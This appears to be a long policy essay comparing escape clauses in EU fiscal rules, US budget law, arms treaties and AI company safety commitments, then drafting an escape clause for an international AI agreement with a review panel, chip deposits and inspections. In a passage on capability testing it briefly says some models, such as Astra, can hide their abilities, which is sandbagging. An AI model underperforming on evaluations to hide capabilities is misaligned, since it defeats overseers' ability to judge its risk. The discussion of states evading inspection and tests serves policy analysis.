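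Compliance with the deficit limit also rises and falls with the economy. In 2007, just before the financial crisis, more than 80% of EU states met both the deficit and debt rules. Far fewer met the structural balance rule, which is designed to exclude the effects of a boom. High compliance in good years was therefore a poor predictor of compliance in the next recession.

A state's duty to correct its deficit by a deadline begins only when the ministers act, so performing that duty is different from staying under a ceiling. The closest evidence on the duty comes from comparing the same countries over time. Relative to the requirement, a state's structural balance was better by about 0.5% of GDP, and its spending growth by about 1%, in years when it was in the deficit procedure. The procedure seems to have had some effect even without a fine. However, most EU states were in the procedure or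 a rescue program between 2011 and 2013, when pressure from lenders was also strong.

After 2011, the EU still counted a state as broadly compliant if it missed its structural balance or spending target by up to 0.5% of GDP. The average shortfall among noncompliant states then converged on about that amount. This was partly an improvement, because earlier shortfalls had been larger, but governments also seem to have planned to use the margin.

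The 2024 reform will make compliance rates from before and after 2025 harder to compare. From 2025, the tracker counts a state as indebted as Italy as compliant if it reduces its debt by one percentage point a year, whereas the old test required about four. The compliance rate can therefore rise even if no government changes its budget.

On average, only about 60% of countries worldwide have complied with their fiscal rules, according to *Fiscal Guardrails against High Debt and Looming Spending Pressures*, a study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by Acalin, Alonso-Albarran and colleagues (2025). The IMF's *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (2025) reports that from 2014 to 2019, about 60% of advanced economies broke their debt rules but only 20% broke their deficit limits. About 40% of emerging and developing economies broke each kind of rule.

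Governments use escape clauses irregularly. Nearly 40% of economies with fiscal rules activated an escape clause during the pandemic, compared with 5% in the global financial crisis, according to an IMF article republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic business group. Many rules had no escape clause in 2008, so the increase does not show how much more willing governments became to use one. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Davoodi, Elger and colleagues, 2022) describes the widespread use of these clauses as a novelty of the pandemic.

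Deviations from the rules often outlast the emergency. The IMF found that they commonly take several years to shrink to average levels, and that many countries still exceeded their limits five years after the pandemic began. A clause's expiry date is therefore a poor guide to when a government will return to its limits. The EU's general clause lasted almost four years, and several states went straight from it into the deficit procedure. Two thirds of countries have also revised their rules, so some governments returned to a different limit from the one they had left.

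Some evidence suggests that specific triggered duties help. According to the IMF, sound correction mechanisms, including rules that specify in advance what a government must do when debt passes a threshold, can lower the risk premium on its bonds by 25%. Lenders apparently expect such rules to matter. But governments willing to adopt a strict rule may also be more careful borrowers in other ways, so the rule may not account for the whole reduction.

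### When high compliance means little

A high compliance rate can also come from promises that require very little. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that states may comply because most treaties require them to do little more than they would have done anyway. They were responding to scholars who had noticed that states usually keep their treaties despite weak enforcement, and who concluded that enforcement was not very important.

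A treaty's depth is how much it requires states to change their behavior. A deeper treaty offers larger gains from cooperation, but usually a larger gain from cheating as well, so it needs a stronger penalty. If each ten points of required tariff cuts adds 2 to the gain from cheating, and the other parties can impose a penalty of 5, states will keep a treaty that requires a cut of 20 points, because cheating gains them only 4. They will break one that requires 30 points, because cheating gains them 6. Negotiators who foresee this will settle for 20, and compliance will be perfect, but only because they gave up on the deeper treaty.

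*Careful Commitments* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2015) found that, in alliances, democracies more often promise each other only consultation and put more limits on their promises to fight. If democracies keep more of their promises, part of the reason may be that they promised less. Anthropic likewise narrowed its duty to add the ASL-3 protections before fulfilling it, but dropped the far more demanding promise to pause.

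The argument is harder to apply to promises of military help, because going to war is a large demand. But allies often share an enemy, and some of those that fought would have done so without a treaty. To measure a promise's effect, researchers have to compare states that made it with similar states that did not.

In *International Law and State Behavior*, Beth Simmons (2000) compared IMF members that had formally accepted a duty not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions with members in similar economic conditions that had not. The duty is tempting to break when foreign currency runs short, but governments that had accepted it were less likely to impose restrictions. This suggests that even a weakly enforced promise can change behavior. Jana von Stein (2005) objected in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* that the governments that signed were already inclined to comply,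 in ways that economic data do not capture. After correcting for this, von Stein found that signing had little effect of its own. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins (2005) then compared closely matched governments and again found that accepting the duty made restrictions less likely.

The exchange leaves the size of the effect uncertain, but both sides accept that a compliance rate alone cannot measure it. Low rates can also mislead. Compliance with the EU's rules has been poor partly because they required large changes from some governments, and a state that misses a demanding target may have changed its budget more than one that meets an easy target.

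### The cases compared

The IMF's *Fiscal Rules, Escape Clauses, and Large Shocks* recommends that a budget escape clause specify which events trigger it, who can activate it, how and when the government returns to the rule, and who controls its use. This checklist is also useful for the other cases. The table adds the default outcome and what a party loses by escaping. For treaty exits, the trigger is the event the leaving state gives as its reason, and the time limit is the notice period.

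| Case | Who declares the trigger | Default outcome | Price of escape | Time limit | Outside review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military alliances, 1816–2003 | Each ally | No help arrives | Loss of reputation | None | None | Performed in half to three quarters of cases |
| EU deficit procedure, 2003 | Ministers | Procedure stops | None | None | Court, but not of failed votes | Stalled, later rewritten |
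| EU fines for Spain and Portugal, 2016 | Ministers | Proposed fine applies | None | None | None in practice | Escaped with fines of zero |
| EU general escape clause, 2020–2023 | Commission and ministers | Clause continues | None | None | Advisory board | Escaped on valid grounds, then a loophole |
| EU defense clauses, 2025–2028 | Ministers | Clause lapses | Lenders' reaction | Four years | Commission checks spending | Escaped on debatable grounds |
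| US deficit targets, 1985–1990 | Budget office | Automatic cuts | None | None | Supreme Court, on who decides | Partly performed, then rewritten |
| US Budget Control Act, 2011–2021 | Budget office | Automatic cuts | Concessions to the other party | Two years per deal | None | Performed in 2013, then largely rewritten |
| US pay-as-you-go act, 2010–2025 | Budget office | Automatic cuts | None | None | None | Rewritten whenever cuts were due |
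| German debt brake, 2020–2025 | Parliament | Normal limit applies | Repayment plan | One year | Constitutional Court | Escaped, with one use annulled; later rewritten |
| US steel tariffs, 2002–2003 | President | Tariffs lapse | Delayed retaliation | Three years | WTO | Breached, then ended early |
| US metal tariffs since 2018 | President | Tariffs continue | None agreed | None | WTO, blocked on appeal | Breached, according to WTO panels |
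| North Korea and the NPT | Leaving state | Exit takes effect | None agreed | Three months | None | Stayed in 1993, breached in 2003 |
| ABM Treaty and landmine exits | Leaving state | Exit takes effect | None agreed | Six months | None | Left lawfully |
| US exits from the Paris Agreement | Leaving state, without a reason | Exit takes effect | None agreed | One year | None | Left, with a missed report before the second exit |
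| New START suspension, 2023 | Russia | Duties continue | Matching suspension | None | None | Breached |
| Iran snapback, 2025 | Any one participant | Sanctions return | No escape clause | 30 days | None | Sanctions returned, but states dispute them |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 duty, 2025 | The company | Nothing happens | None | None | None | Rewritten, then performed |
| Anthropic's pause, 2023–2026 | The company | Nothing happens | None | None | None | Rewritten before it fell due |
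| OpenAI's Critical threshold, 2026 | The company | Nothing happens | Public notice | None | Not required | Probably performed |
| EU high-risk AI duties, 2026 | The calendar | Duties begin | None | New fixed dates | None | Rewritten before they began |

The default made a clear difference to whether an obligation took effect once its trigger fired. American spending cuts went ahead in 2013 although neither party wanted them, and UN sanctions returned in 2025 over the objections of two permanent members of the Security Council, because both were set to take effect unless a vote stopped them. The EU's 2003 procedure, which needed a vote to proceed at each step, stopped partway.

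An automatic consequence is reliable only if the people who want to avoid it can't easily cancel it or prevent it from starting. American pay-as-you-go spending cuts were automatic by law, but Congress canceled them every time. The EU changed its rules so that fines proposed by the Commission would take effect unless member states voted them down, but the Commission then proposed fines of zero. Someone also has to carry out the consequence. The UN sanctions on Iran returned on schedule, but they depend on enforcement by governments that disagree about whether the sanctions are in force.

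Outside review helped when the reviewer's decision had a direct consequence. The German court's ruling removed €60 billion from a climate fund, and the WTO ruling on steel would have brought European duties within days. The EU's Fiscal Board could only criticize the general escape clause, which continued for two more years. But a binding court is not enough. The United States kept its metal tariffs after losing at the WTO because it could appeal to a body that no longer had judges.

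Time limits mattered mainly because they forced a new decision. Germany's parliament had to declare and defend each year's emergency separately, while the EU's general clause simply continued. The suspension of the US Medicare cut also had end dates, and the full cut eventually returned. The four-year limit on the EU's defense clauses has not yet forced any government to justify an extension.

There is less evidence on how penalties for using an escape clause affect compliance. Retaliation probably helped to end the steel tariffs, as the trade model predicts, but few of the other cases had an agreed penalty. The gold standard worked well without a formal penalty or a court because lenders could judge for themselves whether a government's excuse was valid.

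No state that judged its own grounds for leaving a treaty found them insufficient. Anthropic and OpenAI are a partial exception, since both acted before they were certain that a model had crossed a threshold. But Anthropic had just narrowed its duty, and OpenAI formally declared its model Critical only after it had built the safeguards for release. Their conduct is therefore better evidence that companies will declare a trigger when they are ready for it than that they will declare one when they are not.

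The size of the duty may explain as much as any of these features. Congress has left a 2% Medicare cut in place for most of the time since 2013, but it cancelled a $415 billion sequester before it could begin. Downs and colleagues would expect this. Size also complicates the comparison, because governments may accept automatic enforcement and strict review only for duties they can manage. The features would then appear to cause compliance that was actually due to the modest size of the duty.

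The share of successes in the table is not a meaningful overall rate. The cases were included because they were important or well documented, and a threat that deterred everyone from crossing the threshold would have left little to study. Many of the decisions were also not independent. France and Germany protected each other in 2003, and the five states that left the landmine convention were responding to the same neighbor. Even if the table held 20 independent cases chosen at random, and ten were successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

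There are also too few cases to separate the effects of the features. Even if each of the five features in the table had only two possible values, they would form 32 combinations, more than the number of cases. That number also depends on what counts as one case. Counting each year of the Medicare cut separately would add about a dozen performances, and counting each national defense clause separately would turn one escape into 19.

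## Designing an escape clause for AI commitments

There is too little evidence to prove which features make an escape clause work, but anyone drafting an AI agreement between states must still choose some. No such agreement exists yet. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in May 2026, their governments planned talks on AI risks. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, warned against expecting a treaty from the planned September session. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, wanted the talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practices rather than become arms control. However, researchers have already published proposals with exit terms.

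### Exit terms in three proposals

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fear that AI much smarter than humans would cause human extinction. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains a complete draft agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations. Some models had already passed that scale by 2025. The agreement would have no end date, but under Article XV a state could leave on 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its "supreme interests", the phrase used in the nuclear treaties.

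A state that withdrew would gain little. During the notice period, it would have to help inspectors certify that it could no longer build dangerous AI, by giving up or disabling its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Afterwards, the remaining members could still sabotage or even bomb its data centers if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond earlier treaties. A government that thinks its survival depends on leaving is unlikely to spend its last year as a member dismantling its own data centers.

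Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, pays more attention to governments that would refuse or break an agreement they could not leave. Finke proposes limiting training computation for five years. During that time, a new organization would suggest conditions for relaxing the limit, and the members would have to agree on them. If they failed to, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member could leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

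Finke would drop the right to leave if every state able to build frontier AI had joined, because the main reason for leaving would then be gone. Finke also cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships and barred withdrawal for about 14 years. The treaty is weak support, since several parties violated it and Japan eventually gave notice that it would leave. Omitting the clause would still leave states a way out, because Finke thinks that a challenge from a nonmember could count as a fundamental change of circumstances under the Vienna Convention.

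*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a conditional treaty, which works like an if-then commitment between states. Models trained with more than a set amount of computation would undergo audits. If government AI safety institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, the states would have to ensure that its development paused. The recommended provisions include no withdrawal clause, so the general treaty rules would apply, and governments would probably argue over whether the treaty implied a right to withdraw.

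| | Scher and colleagues | Finke | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | No training above 10²⁴ calculations | A limit on training computation | Pause models that the institutes judge too dangerous |
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, then possibly two more | Not specified |
| Ground for leaving | Supreme interests in danger | Extraordinary events | Not specified |
| Notice | 12 months | 4 months | Not specified |
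| Duties after leaving | No large chip clusters, no dangerous AI | None | Not specified |
| Temporary relief for one state | None | None | None |

The last row shows a serious gap. Under all three proposals, a government with one urgent problem would have to meet every obligation, withdraw entirely or breach the agreement. An escape clause would give it another option.

### Whom a notice period protects

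Finke derived the four-month notice period from a scenario. A state outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data center. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, and the fastest schedule for a site drawing a gigawatt of power is 12 months. A member that gave notice on the day construction began would therefore be free of the agreement by the time the outsider could start training. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, since about 70% of the 86 agreements Koremenos and Nau analyzed required longer notice.

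The members that stay face a different danger, which is that a member may leave in order to race. Suppose it already has data centers, while the others need 12 months to get ready. Its head start is their response time minus the notice period, so four months' notice would give it an eight-month head start and 12 months' notice would give it none. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so an eight-month head start would be enough for China to overtake.

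The table applies these figures to four situations, assuming that each month of work closes the gap by one month and that states bound by the agreement make no progress.

| Situation | With 4 months' notice | With 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider seven months behind builds in 4 months and catches up in month 11 | The leaver is free seven months earlier | The leaver is free one month too late |
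| The same outsider needs 12 months to build and catches up in month 19 | The leaver is free 15 months earlier | The leaver is free seven months earlier |
| A member seven months behind leaves, and the others need 12 months to respond | It ends up one month ahead | It gains nothing |
| The leading member leaves, and the others need 12 months to respond | Its lead grows from seven months to 15 | Its lead stays at seven months |

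A short notice period for withdrawal protects a member that has to respond to an outsider, but it gives the remaining members less protection than a long one would when a member leaves to race.

The table probably makes followers too fast at the start of a pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that gets much of its progress by copying the leader. Copying slows down as the gap closes. If G is the gap, a the speed of the follower's own research and δ the share of the gap that copying closes each month, the follower catches a leader that has stopped after

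T = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δG/a)

months. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months. But states keep adding chips during a pause, so a follower that secretly starts a year into the pause needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months from the beginning.

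Gan chose the inputs for illustration, but the pattern is a problem for any fixed notice period. Both dangers grow as the pause goes on, so a member facing an outsider needs to be able to withdraw sooner, while members facing a defector need more warning.

Negotiators can avoid this conflict by setting separate rules for withdrawal and temporary relief. They can require 12 months' notice for withdrawal as long as a member facing an outsider can get temporary relief within weeks.

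### Building the clause from the record

Suppose the basic commitment is that a state will halt work on any model that crosses a capability threshold until the model's protections meet an agreed standard. Someone has to declare that the model has crossed the threshold, and they may have a stake in the decision. In 2003, some of the governments that voted on France's deficit expected to need leniency themselves, and AI companies now judge their own models.

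The proposals only partly solve this problem. Scholefield and colleagues note that safety institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own country, so American officials would judge American models. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspecting a suspected site would require consensus on an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. A standing panel of technical experts, none of them from the state concerned, would be better. Its members should serve until someone replaces them, because the WTO's Appellate Body ran out of judges and the UN panel on Iran never had any members.

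The panel's findings should take effect unless the other members vote them down, as in the reversed vote that the EU adopted for fines. The state concerned should not vote, and neither should any state with a case of its own, since France and Germany protected each other in 2003. This would not work in an agreement with only two members, because excluding one would leave the decision to its rival. With a dozen or more members and a two-thirds rule, the rival could not cancel a finding alone, and it could not create one because findings have to come from the panel.

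Powerful states may still refuse. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss similar voting rules for restrictions built into AI chips. They expect major states to insist on a veto, because the others could otherwise combine against them.

The grounds for relief should be few and specific. Finke rates "extraordinary events" low on both accuracy (how well a condition tracks the real risk) and verifiability. The German court's test for budget emergencies is a better model. Following that test, a government should have to show how the relief would help, in more detail each time it asks again.

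The escape clause should relieve a state only of the halt. Inspections should continue, unlike in North Korea and Russia, where they stopped, because AI chips would be hard to find again. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors can control chips in known facilities and track new ones from a handful of factories, but that finding hidden chips becomes intractable as facilities get smaller. Satellites reliably spot data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A state that expelled inspectors for 90 days could scatter its chips among ordinary buildings.

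Export controls should also stay in place, because a state cannot easily recall chips it has sold. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) already consider shared export controls hard to protect against a member that later breaks the agreement.

### Putting chips in escrow

The trade model showed why using an escape should carry a smaller penalty than breach. An AI agreement could collect both penalties from a deposit held in escrow. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explores this idea for an American promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, and describes three difficulties.

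One question is when to return the deposit, since a state could wait until it had its money back and then break its promise. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips instead of money. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so the deposit could stay there indefinitely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

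Deciding how large a deposit is enough is also hard. A deposit that looks huge today may become trivial to a state that AI has made much richer and more powerful. Setting the deposit as a share of the state's chips would help, because the deposit would grow with the state's computing power, though perhaps not as fast as the gain from winning a race.

Finally, a state with powerful AI might take its chips back by force. The host could destroy the chips first, so the state would have to attack the host and its main target at the same time. Patell and Guest consider the whole idea speculative and doubt that the United States would accept it today.

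Adding a deposit to Gan's example gives a rough idea of what it could do. Two countries have paused. Complying is worth 2.5 to each. Secretly advancing is worth 3.2 to a country that escapes timely detection, but only 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and restarts. If p is the chance of timely detection, a country complies when

2.5 ≥ p · 1.0 + (1 − p) · 3.2,

which requires p to be at least 32%. If a country that is caught in time also loses a deposit worth D, the required chance falls to 0.7 / (2.2 + D). With D at 0.5, a fifth of the value of complying, it is 26%.

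This matters because detection gets harder as the pause goes on. In Gan's example, the countries are willing to pay for enough monitoring to sustain the pause until about month 19. With the deposit, the same monitoring would sustain it until between months 25 and 26. The calculation assumes that the deposit costs a complying country nothing and that a country that escapes timely detection keeps its chips. The gain is modest compared with the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a scenario that Gan discusses.

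The host should destroy forfeited chips rather than give them to the other members, who would then profit from finding a breach. A state that takes relief should also have to refill its deposit, because it would otherwise have less to lose from a breach just when it is most tempted.

### Ending relief

Relief should expire by default, much sooner than it does under the EU's one-year general clause or its four-year clauses for defense. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rules built into chips could lapse after about three months unless the states renewed them, and that a majority could extend the existing rules if the states could not agree on new ones. The same period would suit relief. Renewing relief should be harder than getting it, so renewal should need a vote in favor.

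Returning to compliance is harder than in the earlier cases because a model trained during relief still exists when the relief ends, while a tariff is gone once the government repeals it. The state should store the model under a seal that it cannot break without the inspectors noticing. Others will suspect that it kept a copy, which is another reason to keep inspectors in the data centers throughout. The state should also return to the old limit, as countries did when they returned to the gold standard at the old price. If it could return to a looser limit, every emergency would permanently weaken the agreement.

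### A model clause

In plain words, the clause could read as follows. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

1. When a model reaches the capability threshold, the state where its developer works stops further training of that model and of any more capable one until the protections meet the agreed standard.
2. A standing panel decides whether a model has reached the threshold, whether a ground for relief exists and whether a state has breached the agreement. Nobody from the state concerned takes part. Panel members serve until someone replaces them.
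3. Each state tests every model trained with more than the agreed amount of computation and gives the panel the results within 30 days. If it does not, the model counts as having reached the threshold until the panel receives them.
4. A state may ask for relief from the halt only if a state outside the agreement is about to pass the threshold, or if it needs the halted work to stop an attack already under way. It must show the panel its evidence, in secret if necessary.
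5. The panel answers within 21 days. Its finding takes effect 14 days later unless two thirds of the other members vote against it. The state concerned does not vote, and neither does any state with a case of its own. If the panel does not answer, there is no relief.
6. Relief permits only as much training as the ground requires. Inspections, chip tracking, export controls, the protection of model weights and the upper limit on training stay in force.
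7. Each state keeps a tenth of its AI chips in another country as a deposit. The host destroys a quarter of the deposit if the state takes relief, and all of it if the state breaches the agreement. After a breach, the other members may suspend the same duty at once.
8. Relief ends after 90 days. The state may renew it twice. Each renewal requires new evidence, the votes of two thirds of the other members and the loss of half the deposit. The state refills its deposit before each period begins.
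9. When relief ends, the state stops the work, puts any new model under seal and returns to the old limits.
10. A state may leave the agreement on 12 months' notice. It stays under inspection during that time and cannot take relief.

The last sentence stops a state that has announced its exit from using relief to start racing early. The upper limit in point 6 is an amount of training computation that no member may exceed for any reason.

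### An outsider catches up

Suppose satellites show a nonmember building a large data center. A member asks for relief that day and gets it within 35 days, about three months before the nonmember could start training. With both renewals, the relief lasts until about month 10, and in the table's fast case the nonmember catches up in month 11.

The clause would therefore work much faster than withdrawal, but it would only postpone the main decision. By the tenth month the members would have to stop the outsider or raise the limit for everyone. They might face that choice sooner, because the outsider threatens all of them and each could cite that threat to invoke the clause, as 19 EU governments cited defense. China would be unlikely to hold back while the United States alone resumed training. Point 6 limits the damage by allowing only the training needed to respond to the outsider, and members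 could do that training jointly.

An outsider using small facilities would be a harder case, because no member can prove the ground for invoking the escape clause if nobody can find the outsider's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this problem to grow as dangerous models require less computing power.

### A state will not document its emergency

Suppose a member says it faces a grave security threat, resumes training and refuses to explain. The United States used a similar claim to keep its metal tariffs, but under the model clause the member would get no relief because it had shown the panel nothing. The panel could declare a breach within weeks, and the host would then destroy the deposit.

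The state may have good reasons to keep its evidence secret, which might come from a spy in the country that will vote on the request. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can endanger a state, a problem that Gan's model leaves out. The panel should therefore be able to examine the evidence on the state's territory and tell the members only whether the ground for the request exists. This gives a few experts a great deal of power, and a state that does not trust them will not use the procedure.

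The clause could instead let a state skip the proof by paying a larger penalty. That can work in trade, where the main harm is commercial and a government can repeal the tariff later. But a few months of unrestricted training could do harm that no deposit would repair, so an AI agreement should require both the proof and the penalty.

### A state avoids measuring a capability

A state might also keep the trigger from firing by delaying or weakening the tests that could set it off. A government that wants its companies to win has a reason to do this, as does a company that judges its own models.

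Point 3 discourages delay. Once a training run passes a set amount of computation, which inspectors can measure without testing the model, the state must report results within 30 days or the halt begins. Scholefield and colleagues also treat computation as a first filter. They report a proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil that developers should have to provide evidence of safety, rather than regulators having to prove danger.

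Bad tests are a bigger problem than missing ones. Scholefield and colleagues call the science of such tests immature. They cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A panel that halted every model that passed would stop many harmless ones. Some models, such as Astra, can also hide their abilities, so a model that fails may still be dangerous. The panel therefore needs to run some tests itself, as the technical body could under the draft by Scher and colleagues. Even then, a state could honestly report a wrong result.

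### Would great powers ignore the penalty?

Some states will forfeit the deposit, a tenth of their chips, because they expect AI to give them lasting military dominance. The deposit can only discourage states that see a smaller or less certain advantage.

Aarne and Petrie estimated when two rivals would stay in an agreement. They assumed that each side values winning the race about one and a half times as much as the existing balance of power, and that breaking the agreement first gives it at most a 75% chance of winning. On these assumptions, even a 10% risk of catastrophe in a race could keep both sides in the agreement. The risk would have to be larger if breaking the agreement first almost guaranteed victory.

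Much therefore depends on how quickly the other side can respond. Aarne and Petrie expect agreements that rely on inspection to be more stable than agreements enforced by the chips themselves, because a state that discovers a breach can restart its own work at once, without first unlocking its chips. Point 7 gives members that right. But the threat to restart is not always believable. In one version of Gan's model, where a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, and the follower knows this. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research during the pause has made a race less dangerous.

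A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, argues that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat while the rule of law keeps the United States compliant. It compares this with German behavior under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet behavior in the Cold War. If the paper is right, that is a reason to demand strong inspections or refuse the agreement, but it has little bearing on the escape clause, because a government that plans to cheat in secret has no need to ask for relief. The clause is for governments that would otherwise comply, including an American government facing a Chinese breach.

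### Do some harms rule out any escape?

The model clause grants no relief from inspections, chip tracking or the upper limit, just as some human rights treaties do not allow certain rights to be suspended. Nobody can recall model weights once they are stolen or released, so no emergency should excuse protecting them poorly.

Scher and colleagues would go further. If any AI beyond a certain level would probably kill everyone, whoever builds it, a member that matches an outsider's progress only creates a second source of the danger. The right response would be to stop the outsider, with sanctions first and force as a last resort. On this view, point 4 should not include the outsider ground.

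People who expect protections to work, at least up to a point, may instead think that it is safer for a careful state to lead than a careless one, and that the lead could give it time to develop better protections. The two sides disagree about how dangerous models between the capability threshold and the upper limit would be, and lawyers cannot settle that by drafting. If negotiators cannot agree, they can set the upper limit close to the threshold, so that relief permits little.

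A ban with no escape clause also has risks. A government in real danger may suspend its obligations anyway, as Ukraine did with the landmine convention, and the other parties then have no agreed way to limit the suspension or set an end date.

### Would a strict clause keep states from joining?

Unlike a "supreme interests" clause, this clause would take away a government's right to judge its own emergency. Finke warns that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty. Deposits abroad and votes without a veto would make the agreement even harder for Washington and Beijing to accept.

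In return, the clause would let a state with valid grounds resume limited work in five weeks. Finke's terms would require four months, and those of Scher and colleagues would never allow it. The state would also know that its rivals could not leave overnight or claim an emergency without proof. Peacock and colleagues' finding on long notice periods is weak evidence that governments value this assurance.

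Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and the sharing of AI's benefits the most promising of the other benefits that could attract members. They describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others under which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. This would also increase the penalty for a breach, since a state that lost its certificate would lose customers as well as chips.

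Gan suggests another way to make membership worth more. If both countries in the main example also commit to the same safety research, and inspectors verify it, the pause becomes safer and each has less to gain by breaking it. The pause can then last until about month 25 instead of month 19.

Negotiators could also phase in the strict terms, as Scher and colleagues suggest for their own agreement. States could begin by declaring their chips, admitting inspectors and reporting test results, with a small deposit and a halt that covers only the most dangerous models. But they should agree on the panel, the reversed vote and the 90-day limit at the start, before anyone knows which state will ask for relief first.
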